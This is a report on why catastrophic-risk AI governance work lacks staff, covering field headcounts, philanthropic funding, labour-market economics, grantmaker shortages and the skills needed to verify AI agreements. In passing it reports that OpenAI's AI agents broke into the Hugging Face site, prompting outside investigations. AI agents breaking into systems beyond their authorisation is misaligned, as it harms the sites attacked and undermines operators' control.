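# Why some catastrophic-risk AI governance problems stay unstaffed

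## What does it mean for a governance problem to be unstaffed?

Catastrophic-risk AI governance is the work on laws, institutions, agreements and company rules meant to prevent very large-scale AI disasters. These might include a biological attack planned with a model's help, a cyberattack that brings down essential services, or AI systems that nobody can stop from acting against their operators. The field borders on technical AI safety research, in which people study and change the models themselves. Governance workers deal with who may build models, who inspects them, what companies must disclose, and what rival states could promise each other and verify.

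A problem is unstaffed if people in the field widely judge it important but few or no qualified people work on it full time, whether or not anyone has advertised a job. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), published *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders based on the premise that there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, had given some examples that May in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (posted as lukeprog, 2026). He lists a credible scorecard of AI companies, technology for verifying agreements about AI, and more specialised outside auditors, and puts the number of missing projects in the dozens.

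### Where the work happens

People work on AI governance in governments, AI companies, nonprofits and universities. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports an example of a government task. In October 2026, a US task force called the Super Intelligence Force ordered a report on AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and told the official Emil Michael to set up a way to report AI incidents. Somebody now has to decide what counts as an incident, who must report it, and to whom.

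A governance employee at an AI company might write the rules on which test results hold back a model's release and check that the product teams follow them. Nonprofits can examine a company from outside. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). At universities, much of the work is measurement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, built a classifier that identifies AI development jobs and ran it on US job postings from January 2010 to February 2026 to estimate employers' demand for these workers.

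People often move between these employers, so a government that fills a post can leave one empty at a nonprofit. GovAI, a nonprofit research centre, took a record 74 people through its three-month fellowship in 2025, and that year alumni of its programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, governments needed hundreds of people with technical governance experience when they set up AI safety institutes, and many came from nonprofits. (80,000 Hours is a careers charity, and Coefficient is its main funder.)

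### Four conditions that look alike from outside

An empty post can reflect any of four conditions, though people tend to describe it as a funding gap or a talent gap. A remedy for one condition may do nothing for another.

A problem may be unstaffed because there is no money to fund work on it. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and wanted to found an organisation. They had the skills and a plan, but also other job offers. Coefficient provided seed money in time and the organisation now exists. Brewer thinks a slower grant would probably have lost them. In such cases the remedy is funding, and its timing matters about as much as its amount.

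A governance problem may be unstaffed because nobody has created a job to work on it. The Astralis Foundation, a smaller funder, spent part of autumn 2026 offering about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. Most grants in its *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* were to fall between $100,000 and $2 million. The foundation asked outsiders to propose the projects, so the posts would exist only once somebody had thought of them. A higher salary doesn't help when there is no employer to pay it. Somebody first has to found an organization or, in government, a minister or legislature has to create the office. This kind of gap is also hard to detect by counting job postings. CSET's method works for AI developers because companies advertise for them, but it would find no postings for a problem that no one is responsible for.

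A problem may be unstaffed because a job is open but has no suitable applicant. Coefficient routinely ends hiring rounds with fewer hires than it planned, and in May 2026 it extended a deadline because too few people had applied. The usual remedies are training and a wider search. But employers decide who is suitable, and outsiders dispute their judgement. In the comments under lukeprog's post, the blogger Scott Alexander complained that organisations plead for staff and then turn down the thousands of very smart people who apply. lukeprog replied that specialist jobs, such as those on China or information security, more or less require years of prior work, while generalist jobs often suit new graduates, though only as many as the existing managers can take on. If Alexander is right about some of these jobs, lowering the bar would fill them faster than any fellowship.

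A post may also stay empty because a suitable candidate is not allowed to take it or does not want it. A foreign expert who knows the subject better than anyone may still be barred by citizenship from work that involves state secrets. However much training they get, they can take the job only if the rule changes or the job is redesigned. Better terms or persuasion sometimes win over an unwilling candidate. 80,000 Hours mentions a grantmaker who travelled abroad and persuaded a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run a safety organisation. But candidates often still refuse, and when a strong one turns down an offer from Coefficient, there is frequently no second choice.

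A single problem can pass through several of these in turn. Suppose a donor decides to fund an institute that works out how states could verify an agreement on AI chips. The money is now available, but nobody has planned the institute. A founder plans it, advertises for an engineer who also knows arms control, and gets no good applications. Two years later a good candidate applies but cannot get the security clearance. Depending on when they looked, an observer would have blamed a lack of funding or the government.

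### How many people there are

Staffing is usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full working time. In the best-known count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated the whole AI safety field at about 1,100 FTE in September 2025. Around 600 did technical research and 500 did non-technical work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022, McAleese had estimated 300 and 100, respectively.

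The non-technical figure is the closest thing to a separate count for governance, but it is imprecise. The table lists 489 FTE at 45 organisations. About 85 of those work for governments or the European Union (50 of them at the European AI Office), 20 at AI companies, a little over 50 at university centres, and the remaining 330 or so mostly at nonprofits. McAleese labels only 223 of the 489 "governance"; the rest do research, forecasting, advocacy or similar work. Some of the listed organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, spend much of their effort on harms well short of catastrophe. The table also includes no governance staff at Anthropic and omits the think tank RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Redwood Research is in the technical table, although investigating a company's runaway agents is governance work by most definitions.

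The method explains some of this. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess for each organisation. One reader pointed out that revisions to the technical figures for past years had always been upward, and estimated from their size that the current number might be 50 to 100 percent too low.

The figure of 1,400 FTE for May 2026 is an extrapolation from these counts. Marcus Abramovitch, commenting under lukeprog's post, took McAleese's totals for 2022 and 2025 and assumed that exponential growth had continued. Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years means growth of about 40 percent a year, and eight more months at that rate give just under 1,400. A Coefficient grantmaker who posts as "cb", speaking in a personal capacity, replied that the number was probably too low. In cb's view, the 2025 count had missed staff at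 AI companies and academics whose research bears on AI safety, and the model behind it was too odd to trust estimates built on it. But cb had no better figure, and there does not seem to be one. For AI companies, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated in March that the people focused on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred.

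If the non-technical half kept growing at the 30 percent a year that McAleese measured, it had about 600 people in May 2026. Doubling that to allow for everyone the count missed gives 1,200 people, spread across all the laws, treaties, standards and inspection regimes the subject involves, in every country. It is quite possible for a field of that size to have important problems that nobody is working on.

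### How much money there is

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017. In 2025, Coefficient alone gave over $400 million. For 2026, lukeprog expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. That amount covers technical research as well as governance. Coefficient directs Good Ventures' giving and also advises dozens of other funders, whose grants would add to the $1 billion. By mid-2026, philanthropists had given less than $5 billion to AI safety in total, according to 80,000 Hours' best guess.

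A billion dollars is about $700,000 for each of Abramovitch's 1,400 people, many of whom are paid by a company or government and need no grant. The comparison is crude, since grants also pay for computing power, events and training, and the true headcount is likely higher. Even so, the field as a whole doesn't seem short of money. Some parts of it still are, including political advocacy, because US law limits what charities can do.

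Much larger sums may come from the wealth of AI companies. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that this wealth could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. 80,000 Hours reports the upper end of the forecast as $100 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, put the figure at roughly $40 billion a year, which Stan describes as a modelled projection that depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. These forecasts cover giving to every cause, but a tenth of the lowest forecast would be more than three times what Good Ventures expected to put into AI in 2026.

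It is easy to confuse pledged money, which has been promised, with liquid money, which the owner could hand over today, and spent money, which has left the donor and is paying for work. The seven founders of Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock. In late October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued that pledge at the price of the last private share sale. At the price of the public offering less than a month later, it was worth $112 billion, so it had grown by more than $30 billion before anyone gave anything. Anthropic told investors that the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and the founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients.

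Turning this into cash takes time. The founders may have to wait up to a year before they can sell all their shares. Many employees can neither sell nor give away most of theirs until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The company has also put 5 percent of its stock, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund, but has announced no timetable for paying it out. Even after money is donated, it can sit in a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends grants later, because the law sets no minimum annual payout. Canelakes gives a small example from outside AI safety, in which Anthropic pledged $50 million through such a fund to charities around San Francisco and the first payment to reach them was $500,000.

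The money could also shrink or go to other causes. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years, and one guessed above 10 percent. A fall of that size would cut the founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion, and Chen suspects that the older AI safety donors also hold a lot of AI stock. At the end of November, Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Good Ventures and Coefficient had now committed $4.5 billion to global health over three years. Their global health budget for 2026 is about the same size as their AI budget.

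### The doubling test

Since the four conditions call for different remedies, it helps to ask the same question about every barrier: if the budget for this post doubled today, would the post be filled within a year, within several years, or not at all? This test is original to this report. "Budget" here means all the liquid money for the post, covering salary, support staff, equipment and the cost of the search.

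Brewer's two researchers would have been at work within a year, and probably within weeks. A post that requires an engineer with a decade in arms control might be filled in several years, if the extra money went to training someone or recruiting one of the few who qualify. No salary can get even the best foreign candidate into a post that is closed to foreigners, and an office that no legislature has created cannot hire at all. "Not at all" here means only that money would not fill the post, since a change in the law might fill it in a month.

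A weakness of the test is that it is applied to one post at a time. A nonprofit with a doubled budget could fill its vacancy next week by hiring someone from the UK AI Security Institute, but that would leave a vacancy at the institute. In a field of several hundred people, this happens often enough to matter, so a post counts as filled only if the hire does not leave an equally important one empty.

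## Why can posts stay empty when money is plentiful?

Economists have studied the same competition for a limited pool of people in the market for scientists and engineers, whose numbers also depend on years of training. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (Romer 2001) starts from the fact that spending on researchers equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay. If a government or donor doubles the spending, the number can double, pay can double, or both can rise by less. If the number is fixed, employers cannot all end up with more people, even though each sees a new grant as a chance to hire.

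### How much of a bigger budget goes into pay

What decides the split is supply elasticity, the percentage by which the number of available workers rises when pay rises by one percent. Call it e, and suppose it is the same at every level of pay. The number of workers is then proportional to w^e, where w is the wage, and the total wage budget is proportional to w^(1+e). If the budget grows by a factor g, pay grows by a factor of g^(1/(1+e)) and the workforce by g^(e/(1+e)). For a doubled budget, g is 2:

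| Elasticity (e) | Growth in workforce | Growth in pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 5% | 91% |
| 0.14 | 9% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 78% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% |

The values 0.2 and 2 are illustrations of a slow and a fast response. There does not seem to be an estimate for AI governance. But the gap between them matters a great deal to a donor. Take a field of 600 people who earn $100,000 each, so that doubling the wage budget costs another $60 million a year. With an elasticity of 2, the money brings in about 350 more people at roughly $170,000 each. With an elasticity of 0.2 it brings in 73, at a cost of more than $800,000 each, because most of the new money goes to people who were already doing the work. (The model assumes that everyone in the field gets the same rise. A funder who could pay only the newcomers more would do better, at least until their colleagues found out.)

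Measured elasticities for researchers can be even lower than the 0.2 in the illustration. In *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025) matched US patents from 1970 to 2019 with the stock-market value of the inventions. When the average value of patents in a research field rose by 1 percent, the number of inventors applying for patents in that field rose by only 0.14 percent. The figure was 0.17 percent up to 1995 and 0.07 percent afterwards. In their model, a fall like this can come from deeper specialisation, which makes it harder for researchers to change fields. Patent values are a stand-in for pay, and inventors are not policy analysts, so this is only a check on the illustration.

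Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared the wages of US scientists with federal research spending. Most research spending goes to salaries, and Goolsbee found that a significant part of any increase in spending went into raising them. During the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending rose by 11 percent as a share of GDP. Romer reports Goolsbee's estimates that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 percent. If federal money had been the only source of demand for physicists, more than half of the increase would have gone into their pay, which corresponds to a supply elasticity of about 0.7. But industry also employed many physicists, so total demand probably grew by less than 11 percent and the true elasticity was probably lower.

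Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effectiveness of government research spending may be 30 to 50 percent too high. The spending raised researchers' pay, which also hurt employers that got no federal money, since they had to match it. The same could happen in AI governance if a large donor's grantees raised their salaries and a university centre or a small nonprofit could not match them.

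Supply can respond much more strongly than this when people have time to train. US petroleum engineering had been stable for three decades when, in the early 2000s, a generation of engineers retired just as oil prices jumped, and starting salaries rose sharply. According to *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*, universities then quadrupled the number of petroleum graduates between 2003 and 2013, and almost all of these graduates were American. In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Ryoo and Rosen (2004) likewise found that engineering enrolment is remarkably sensitive to career prospects. So the elasticity of supply may be close to 0.2 for a donor who wants people this year, but it could be 2 or higher over a decade.

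Petroleum engineering had an existing degree, well-known employers and starting salaries that students could look up. Most governance problems lack these advantages. According to the National Academies, the supply of workers is inelastic in the short run when students don't know which fields are opening up, when changing fields takes a lot of retraining, or when institutions keep wages from moving. Someone who might design inspections of AI data centres faces all three obstacles.

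Admitting people from abroad is quicker than training them. Romer compares the two using US doctorates in natural science and engineering, which universities expanded from 1986. By 1995, annual awards to US citizens had risen from about 8,000 to around 10,000, while those to foreigners had doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. For engineers in general, the National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) puts the delay in recruiting from abroad at no more than a year, the time needed to apply for a visa.

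### Why vacancies can last for years

The formulas above describe a market in which pay has finished adjusting. Scarce people are expensive in such a market, but any employer who offers the going rate can hire one, so the formulas do not explain why a post stays empty.

American employers had complained for years that they could not find engineers and scientists when Arrow and Capron (1959) proposed an explanation in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*. They argued that pay takes time to adjust and demand keeps rising in the meantime. Employers who need more engineers first find themselves with vacancies, then slowly raise their offers. By the time the offers reach a level that would have been enough at the start, employers need still more engineers. Arrow and Capron attributed the shortage mostly to how fast demand was growing and partly to slow adjustment. Köllő, Nagy and Tóth explain in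 *How to Define Labour Shortage* that how quickly pay reacts depends partly on institutions and on how many people work under long contracts.

*Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958), a companion paper, gives the mathematics. For a single profession, suppose employers want r more workers each year. Each extra $1,000 of pay attracts a more candidates and leads employers to give up b posts. For every unfilled post, pay in the profession rises by k thousand dollars a year. The number of vacancies then climbs towards r/(k(a+b)) and levels off, while pay keeps rising by r/(a+b) thousand dollars a year.

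As an invented example, suppose r is 30, a and b are both 1, and k is a quarter. The market settles at 60 vacancies, and pay rises by $15,000 every year but never fills them all. If employers reacted twice as fast, there would be 30 vacancies and the same annual rise. Pay would catch up only if demand stopped growing. Some empty posts are therefore likely in a field that grows by 30 percent a year, as the non-technical half of AI safety did between 2022 and 2025, even if every employer behaves sensibly.

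Arrow's full model includes many professions, and workers can move between them. In this model, pay eventually rises even in professions where demand has not grown, because neighbouring professions draw workers away. This matters for governance organisations that recruit security engineers, since AI companies want the same engineers.

Köllő and colleagues recount that David Blank and George Stigler disputed the shortage of engineers in 1957. Blank and Stigler distinguished several meanings of "shortage". They rejected one of these, having too few people for some important goal such as keeping up with the Soviet Union, because it has no clear criterion. Instead, they asked whether supply was growing more slowly than demand at recent wages, looked at relative pay since 1929, and found no significant shortage of engineers. An unstaffed problem is closest to the meaning they rejected, since it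 may not show up in vacancies or pay.

Köllő and colleagues are also wary of employers' complaints. They cite research finding that Russian firms that complained of shortages were less efficient and paid less than average, and did not respond by raising wages or training more people. In Hungary, over 80 percent of industrial companies complained of a shortage while reporting vacancies of barely 2 percent. Some of that gap reflects real shortages, because firms often do not create jobs they expect to be unable to fill. But a complaint alone does not show whether workers are unavailable or the employer is unwilling to change its terms.

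### What happened when the NIH budget doubled

Congress roughly doubled the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. Universities built laboratories and hired researchers, many of whom would have to win NIH grants to keep their jobs. For several years after that, the budget rose more slowly than the cost of research.

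By that time the new researchers had arrived. Applications for research grants nearly doubled between 1998 and 2006, and the share that succeeded fell from about 31 percent to about 20 percent. Because a typical grant ran for about four years, awards made in 2002 were still using up money that new applicants needed in 2005. Scientists with a PhD were on average about 42 when they won their first major independent grant, some six years older than in 1980, and the doubling of the budget did nothing to reverse that. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen concluded in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009) that the rapid rise in funding and the slowdown after it had caused substantial adjustment problems and left the old problems of scientific careers unsolved.

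In this case the money did produce more researchers, but too late. Engineering has gone through similar cycles, in which high pay draws in students who graduate at about the same time some years later, after demand has fallen. AI safety donors face the same risk if they fund many three-month fellowships based on pledges that may shrink. A steadier increase, announced in advance and with money kept back for later years, would have been better for the NIH's young researchers. That approach is harder to recommend to donors who believe the next two or three years are the critical ones for AI.

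### The shortage of grantmakers

The most disputed shortage in AI safety is of grantmakers, who investigate proposals, recommend which to fund, and often help reshape them. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated in March that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this full time for AI safety. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient for the Astralis Foundation, called the figure a low-confidence one from twenty minutes' work. At $1 billion a year, each grantmaker is responsible for $17 million to $33 million.

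Hazell also compared old staff lists and found that the number of Coefficient programme staff working on catastrophic risks roughly doubled from 2019 to 2022, then grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 over the next three years, or about 25 to 35 percent a year. Coefficient's AI spending was on course to more than double in 2026 alone.

lukeprog says that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. With one fewer, that money usually sits in an account for another year. Coefficient had even closed a standing request for proposals so that its staff could spend their time on other grants. Hazell describes what this looked like from the inside: proposals that were plausibly good enough were regularly rejected, or waited too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them. Several other funders told 80,000 Hours that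 they had the same problem.

These sources have an interest in the matter, because lukeprog was advertising jobs and Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. But Hazell had already left, and admitted that Coefficient had probably "just straight up made mistakes" by hiring too slowly. It is also hard to see why a funder with staff to spare would close a popular programme.

Scott Alexander found the story hard to reconcile with what other funders do. As a quick proof of concept, Alexander named five organisations (Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell) that could each make good use of another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for which Alexander has sometimes worked, recruits people for a month or two to distribute millions of dollars to groups like these. Alexander argued that Coefficient could do the same if this approach works, and that the fund should stop if it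 does harm.

lukeprog declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It may want funders other than Coefficient. It may have uses for the money that are worthwhile but fall below Coefficient's bar. It may have found new uses since its last grant, or it may be waiting in the queue. The last two support the claim that staff time is short, while the first has nothing to do with it and the second is a decision about standards. Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

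Alexander's point is partly right. Funders could give some money faster and with less scrutiny, and a commenter called Larks suggested an easy step, which was for Coefficient to tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of the four reasons applied to each group. But $50 million is about 5 percent of what Coefficient expected to give in the year. Larger grants to existing organisations also do little for a problem that none of them works on.

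Marcus Abramovitch disputed the idea that grantmakers are overstretched. With about 1,400 people in AI safety and 50 grantmakers, there is one grantmaker for every 28 workers. If an average organisation has ten staff (a figure Abramovitch got by asking Claude), each grantmaker is responsible for fewer than three organisations. Many of the 1,400 need no grant, and many grants are renewals that should take little time.

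The Coefficient grantmaker "cb" replied that the better comparison was with people who could work on AI safety if funded. Abramovitch objected that this could include nearly everyone alive. Both have a point. The workload depends on the number and difficulty of new decisions, which a count of existing workers does not measure. Coefficient turns down or never reaches many proposals, and those take time without adding to the 1,400. But Abramovitch also asked whether surplus money might be a reason for grantmakers to leave and do the work themselves, and the replies did not settle that.

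Another commenter, Buhl, asked why Coefficient did not simply investigate less, since its grantmakers spend a lot of time forming their own detailed views of each grant. Hazell replied that the field seemed to have already lowered its standard of investigation over the past year. Investigating less can save only so much, because the legal and administrative costs of a grant hardly depend on its size, as a commenter called Jay K noted. Other fields avoid the problem by paying outside experts to review applications part time. That seems worth copying, although in AI safety the reviewers will often know the applicants or work for a rival.

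Coefficient's case against lowering its hiring standard is weaker. It had extended its deadline for lack of applications, but a commenter later posted a rejection email for the same roles that mentioned over 1,500 applications. lukeprog says that too few applicants meet the standard, and that weaker hires would take up managers' time, which is also scarce. Hazell adds that a bad grant is harder to catch than a bad research paper, which colleagues can review before anyone else sees it. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but nobody outside Coefficient can tell whether the candidates who narrowly missed the standard would have done badly, and several of its successful grantmakers came straight from university.

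Pay is unlikely to be the obstacle. A salary of $500,000 would be less than 2 percent of the $30 million that a new grantmaker is expected to give out, so Coefficient could afford almost any offer. By the doubling test, more money would not fill these posts within a year. They may fill over several years, as recent recruits become able to supervise others. Coefficient would fill them sooner if it accepted more risk, and with over $1 billion available to grant, it probably should accept some.

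### Active grantmaking and the shortage of founders

Much of the new staff time would go into active grantmaking. Instead of waiting for applications, the grantmaker studies an area, identifies a gap, writes a plan for a project or organisation to fill it, and looks for someone to run it. The first hires, the budget and the board come next. This takes far more staff time per dollar than judging a proposal, and Hazell warns that the work is often so poorly defined that anyone who isn't a strong self-starter can easily get stuck. Still, active grantmaking targets unstaffed problems more directly than other kinds do. lukeprog says that Coefficient turned towards it because many critical gaps had attracted no good applications.

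Whether grantmakers can create good projects matters more than how many grantmakers there are, as Aaron Scher argued under lukeprog's post. If strong applicants and money were both plentiful, funders could get by with few staff and a fairly low bar. Scher thinks money is plentiful but strong applicants are scarce, so extra grantmakers help only if they can create good projects that would not otherwise exist. Scher expected this to be very hard, had seen no evidence to justify confidence in it, and suggested spending more on ordinary training and recruitment.

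The public evidence consists of success stories. The longest one Hazell quotes is about MATS, a research training programme. Coefficient gave $250,000 in 2019 to its forerunner, then a side project of some students. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety or security. This is good evidence for small, early grants, but the students had thought of the programme themselves.

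A closer example comes from 80,000 Hours. While at Coefficient, Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, then a research organisation, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute did so with a Coefficient grant. It had already considered the idea, so it might have started the fellowship later without Hazell's advice. lukeprog reports "strong success" with active grantmaking in general, and Hazell says that many of the best examples are too sensitive to publish. But without a list of attempts that includes the failures, an outsider can't tell whether one search in two produces a working organisation or one in ten.

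Finding the founder may be the hardest step. Buhl, who has done some work of this kind, thought it usually more effective to found one organisation yourself than to get other people to found a couple, because a vision is difficult to pass on and anyone talented enough is probably already doing something as good. lukeprog agrees that founders are scarce but argues that staff time can produce more of them. lukeprog attributes much of Coefficient's success to finding people outside its immediate networks who went on to build large new organisations that address critical gaps. When such people are new to AI safety, they meet the requirement of the doubling test by adding to the field instead of moving around within it.

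Funders and new organisations also compete for some of the same people. Hazell thinks that founding and scaling very ambitious organisations is probably even more neglected than grantmaking, and that for someone who could do either, the choice is close. If Coefficient hires that person as a grantmaker, it has more capacity to look for founders but one fewer potential founder to find.

### Paying for results and commissioning projects

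Some people would rather spend the money in ways that need fewer grantmakers, the simplest of which is a prize. The donor promises a sum for a specified result and lets anyone try, so nobody has to judge in advance who is likely to succeed. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a privately built craft that could carry people to the edge of space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams entered and together spent more than $100 million, and one of them won in 2004. The Google Lunar X Prize, for landing a privately funded rover on the moon, expired in 2018 without a winner.

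An advance market commitment works on a larger scale. Donors promise to help pay for a product if somebody makes it. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion this way for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and manufacturers have since supplied enough for well over 100 million children. Some of the vaccines were already far along in development when the donors made the pledge, so it is hard to say how much of the supply resulted from it.

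AI governance does not seem to have a prize or commitment of this size, and the method suits only some of its problems. It could work for equipment that verifies an agreement on AI chips, because a donor can specify what the equipment must detect and have experts try to fool it. It is harder to use for a scorecard of AI companies, because the scorecard's value depends on whether investors and officials come to trust it. An incident-reporting system needs a government to run it, which no contestant can supply. Contestants must also cover their own costs until they win, which is easier for a company than for an official or an academic. If a problem needs a rare specialist, a prize gives that person another reason to work on it but does not train others. The main advantage of a prize is that it can reach capable people the funders have never heard of.

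Commissioning splits the grantmaker's job into parts. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, runs a programme called the Launch Sequence, which invites project ideas from people who don't want to carry them out themselves. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes, develops the idea into a plan, introduces it to donors and helps look for someone to lead it. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, wants to employ people full time to find neglected problems and define them well enough for somebody else to take over.

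Both approaches save the funder's time at the start, when someone has to notice a gap and design a project for it. They also let a person with a good idea contribute without changing jobs. There is little evidence on results so far. Jay K, replying to Scher, counted some Launch Sequence projects among the successes of active grantmaking but gave no details. Once a plan is ready, the programme still has to find someone to lead it, often from the same few people Coefficient is trying to recruit.

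## Which combinations of skills are rare, and how long do they take to build?

The projects funders commission often require two skills that people rarely learn together. For example, many engineers can secure a computer chip, and many diplomats know how states cheat on treaties, but very few people know enough about both to notice that a clause in a draft treaty would be impossible to check.

### What employers say they cannot find

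Hiring managers across AI safety, interviewed in late 2025 about what applicants lacked, most wanted governance candidates with both policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make regulations. The managers thought people could learn much of this only by working in or near a government. By spring 2026, employers also seemed short of experienced political operators and of senior managers who already knew the field, which left them choosing between young people who understood AI safety and experienced people who did not. GovAI also reports rising demand for people in non-research roles, such as running programmes, handling communications or dealing with policymakers.

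This evidence is thin. Only a few of the 2025 interviews concerned governance, and employers publish little about which of their searches failed.

In 2023, research organisations, think tanks and AI companies mainly wanted people who could develop policy. This work involved judging whether a policy would do more good than harm, then working out which office should adopt it, under what authority and with what technical details. Employers also had trouble finding technical people who could take on poorly defined questions, such as how well developers would learn to train a model across many small groups of computers instead of one large one.

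A year later, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed policy documents from the EU, the US and China and found that many relied on technical tools that did not exist. For example, the EU and the US both required developers to report very large training runs, but regulators had no way to check whether one was taking place. Reuel and colleagues wanted AI researchers to help governments set priorities, turn them into precise requirements and enforce them.

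Since then, some of the work has moved from proposing rules to applying them. GovAI expected much of its 2026 research on risk management to cover how companies can comply with new laws in California, New York and the EU. Engineers have also begun to build tamper-resistant tools for monitoring AI training, which researchers in 2023 were still studying the feasibility of. People who have run audits or designed circuits are often more useful for this work than policy generalists, but they have plenty of other job offers. In the Linux Foundation's *2026 State of Tech Talent Europe Report* (2026), 48 percent of European employers were short of cybersecurity staff, and 61 percent of organisations had gaps in AI security and risk management.

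### Verifying an international agreement on AI

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. According to IFP, the think tank that runs the Launch Sequence, an agreement to pace this development would probably need strong ways for each side to check that the other is complying. It is difficult to find out what a rival's data centres are doing without also learning the rival's secrets.

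Somebody first has to turn a vague political aim, such as "slow down", into a claim that an inspector can test. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, gives examples in its statement *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, such as that a set of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses three ways to check such claims, based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure. To choose well among them, a person has to know how companies train models and what a government would tolerate inside its data centres.

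Security engineers then have to design the equipment. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the design that most participants at a Berkeley workshop agreed on. The owner of a data centre declares what its chips are computing. Devices fitted to the existing equipment record network traffic, and the declarations are checked by a sealed group of computers that can send almost nothing out. Amodo is building a pilot version on a rack of Nvidia chips. Its checker repeats declared work to see whether the results match.

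The engineers must assume that the owner will tamper with the devices and that foreign hackers will attack them, because a monitor with access to the whole network would be a tempting way in. Cankaya's list of the people needed includes data-centre network engineers, cryptographers, hardware security specialists and people who have built equipment for high-frequency trading. Most of them will have a four-year engineering degree and several years' experience designing hardware or breaking its security. Some will also have a doctorate, which takes about five more years.

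This equipment works only in data centres that the inspectors know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on recording everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, does not cover undeclared chips. IFP would have intelligence agencies find those chips, since they can use satellite images, infrared sensing and information on the chip supply chain. Analysts learn much of the skill needed for this through secret work.

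Inspection design is a separate skill. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) scored 31 arms control agreements on six features: how many mechanisms they contain, how deep inspectors' access goes, how independent inspectors are, how automatically an inspection starts, what the agreement provides on satellites and other national means of observation, and which phases it covers. Someone has to decide all six for AI. An inspector who may open a server rack will catch more cheating than one who may only read a power meter, but could also steal more. There is no standard degree in inspection design. People usually learn it in the agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites, or in the ministries that receive the inspectors. Some of what they know will not carry over to AI, because a data centre, unlike a warhead, can be switched to a different use in seconds between visits.

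A lawyer then has to write the treaty's text. A limit on large training runs does little if a company can avoid it by splitting one run into two smaller ones, so the definition of a "run" could decide whether the treaty works. In the United States, a law degree takes seven years at university, and most treaty lawyers then spend years in a government department before they can draft binding text alone. Negotiators take as long to train, and much of their value comes from knowing the other side, often including its language.

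Training for all of this in sequence would take one person well over twenty years. The estimate is based on typical lengths of study and practice, since nobody seems to have measured how long people take to become competent in AI verification itself. But a second skill usually takes less time than the first, because the person needs only enough of it to work with specialists. An engineer might learn the basics of arms control in a year or two at a foreign ministry.

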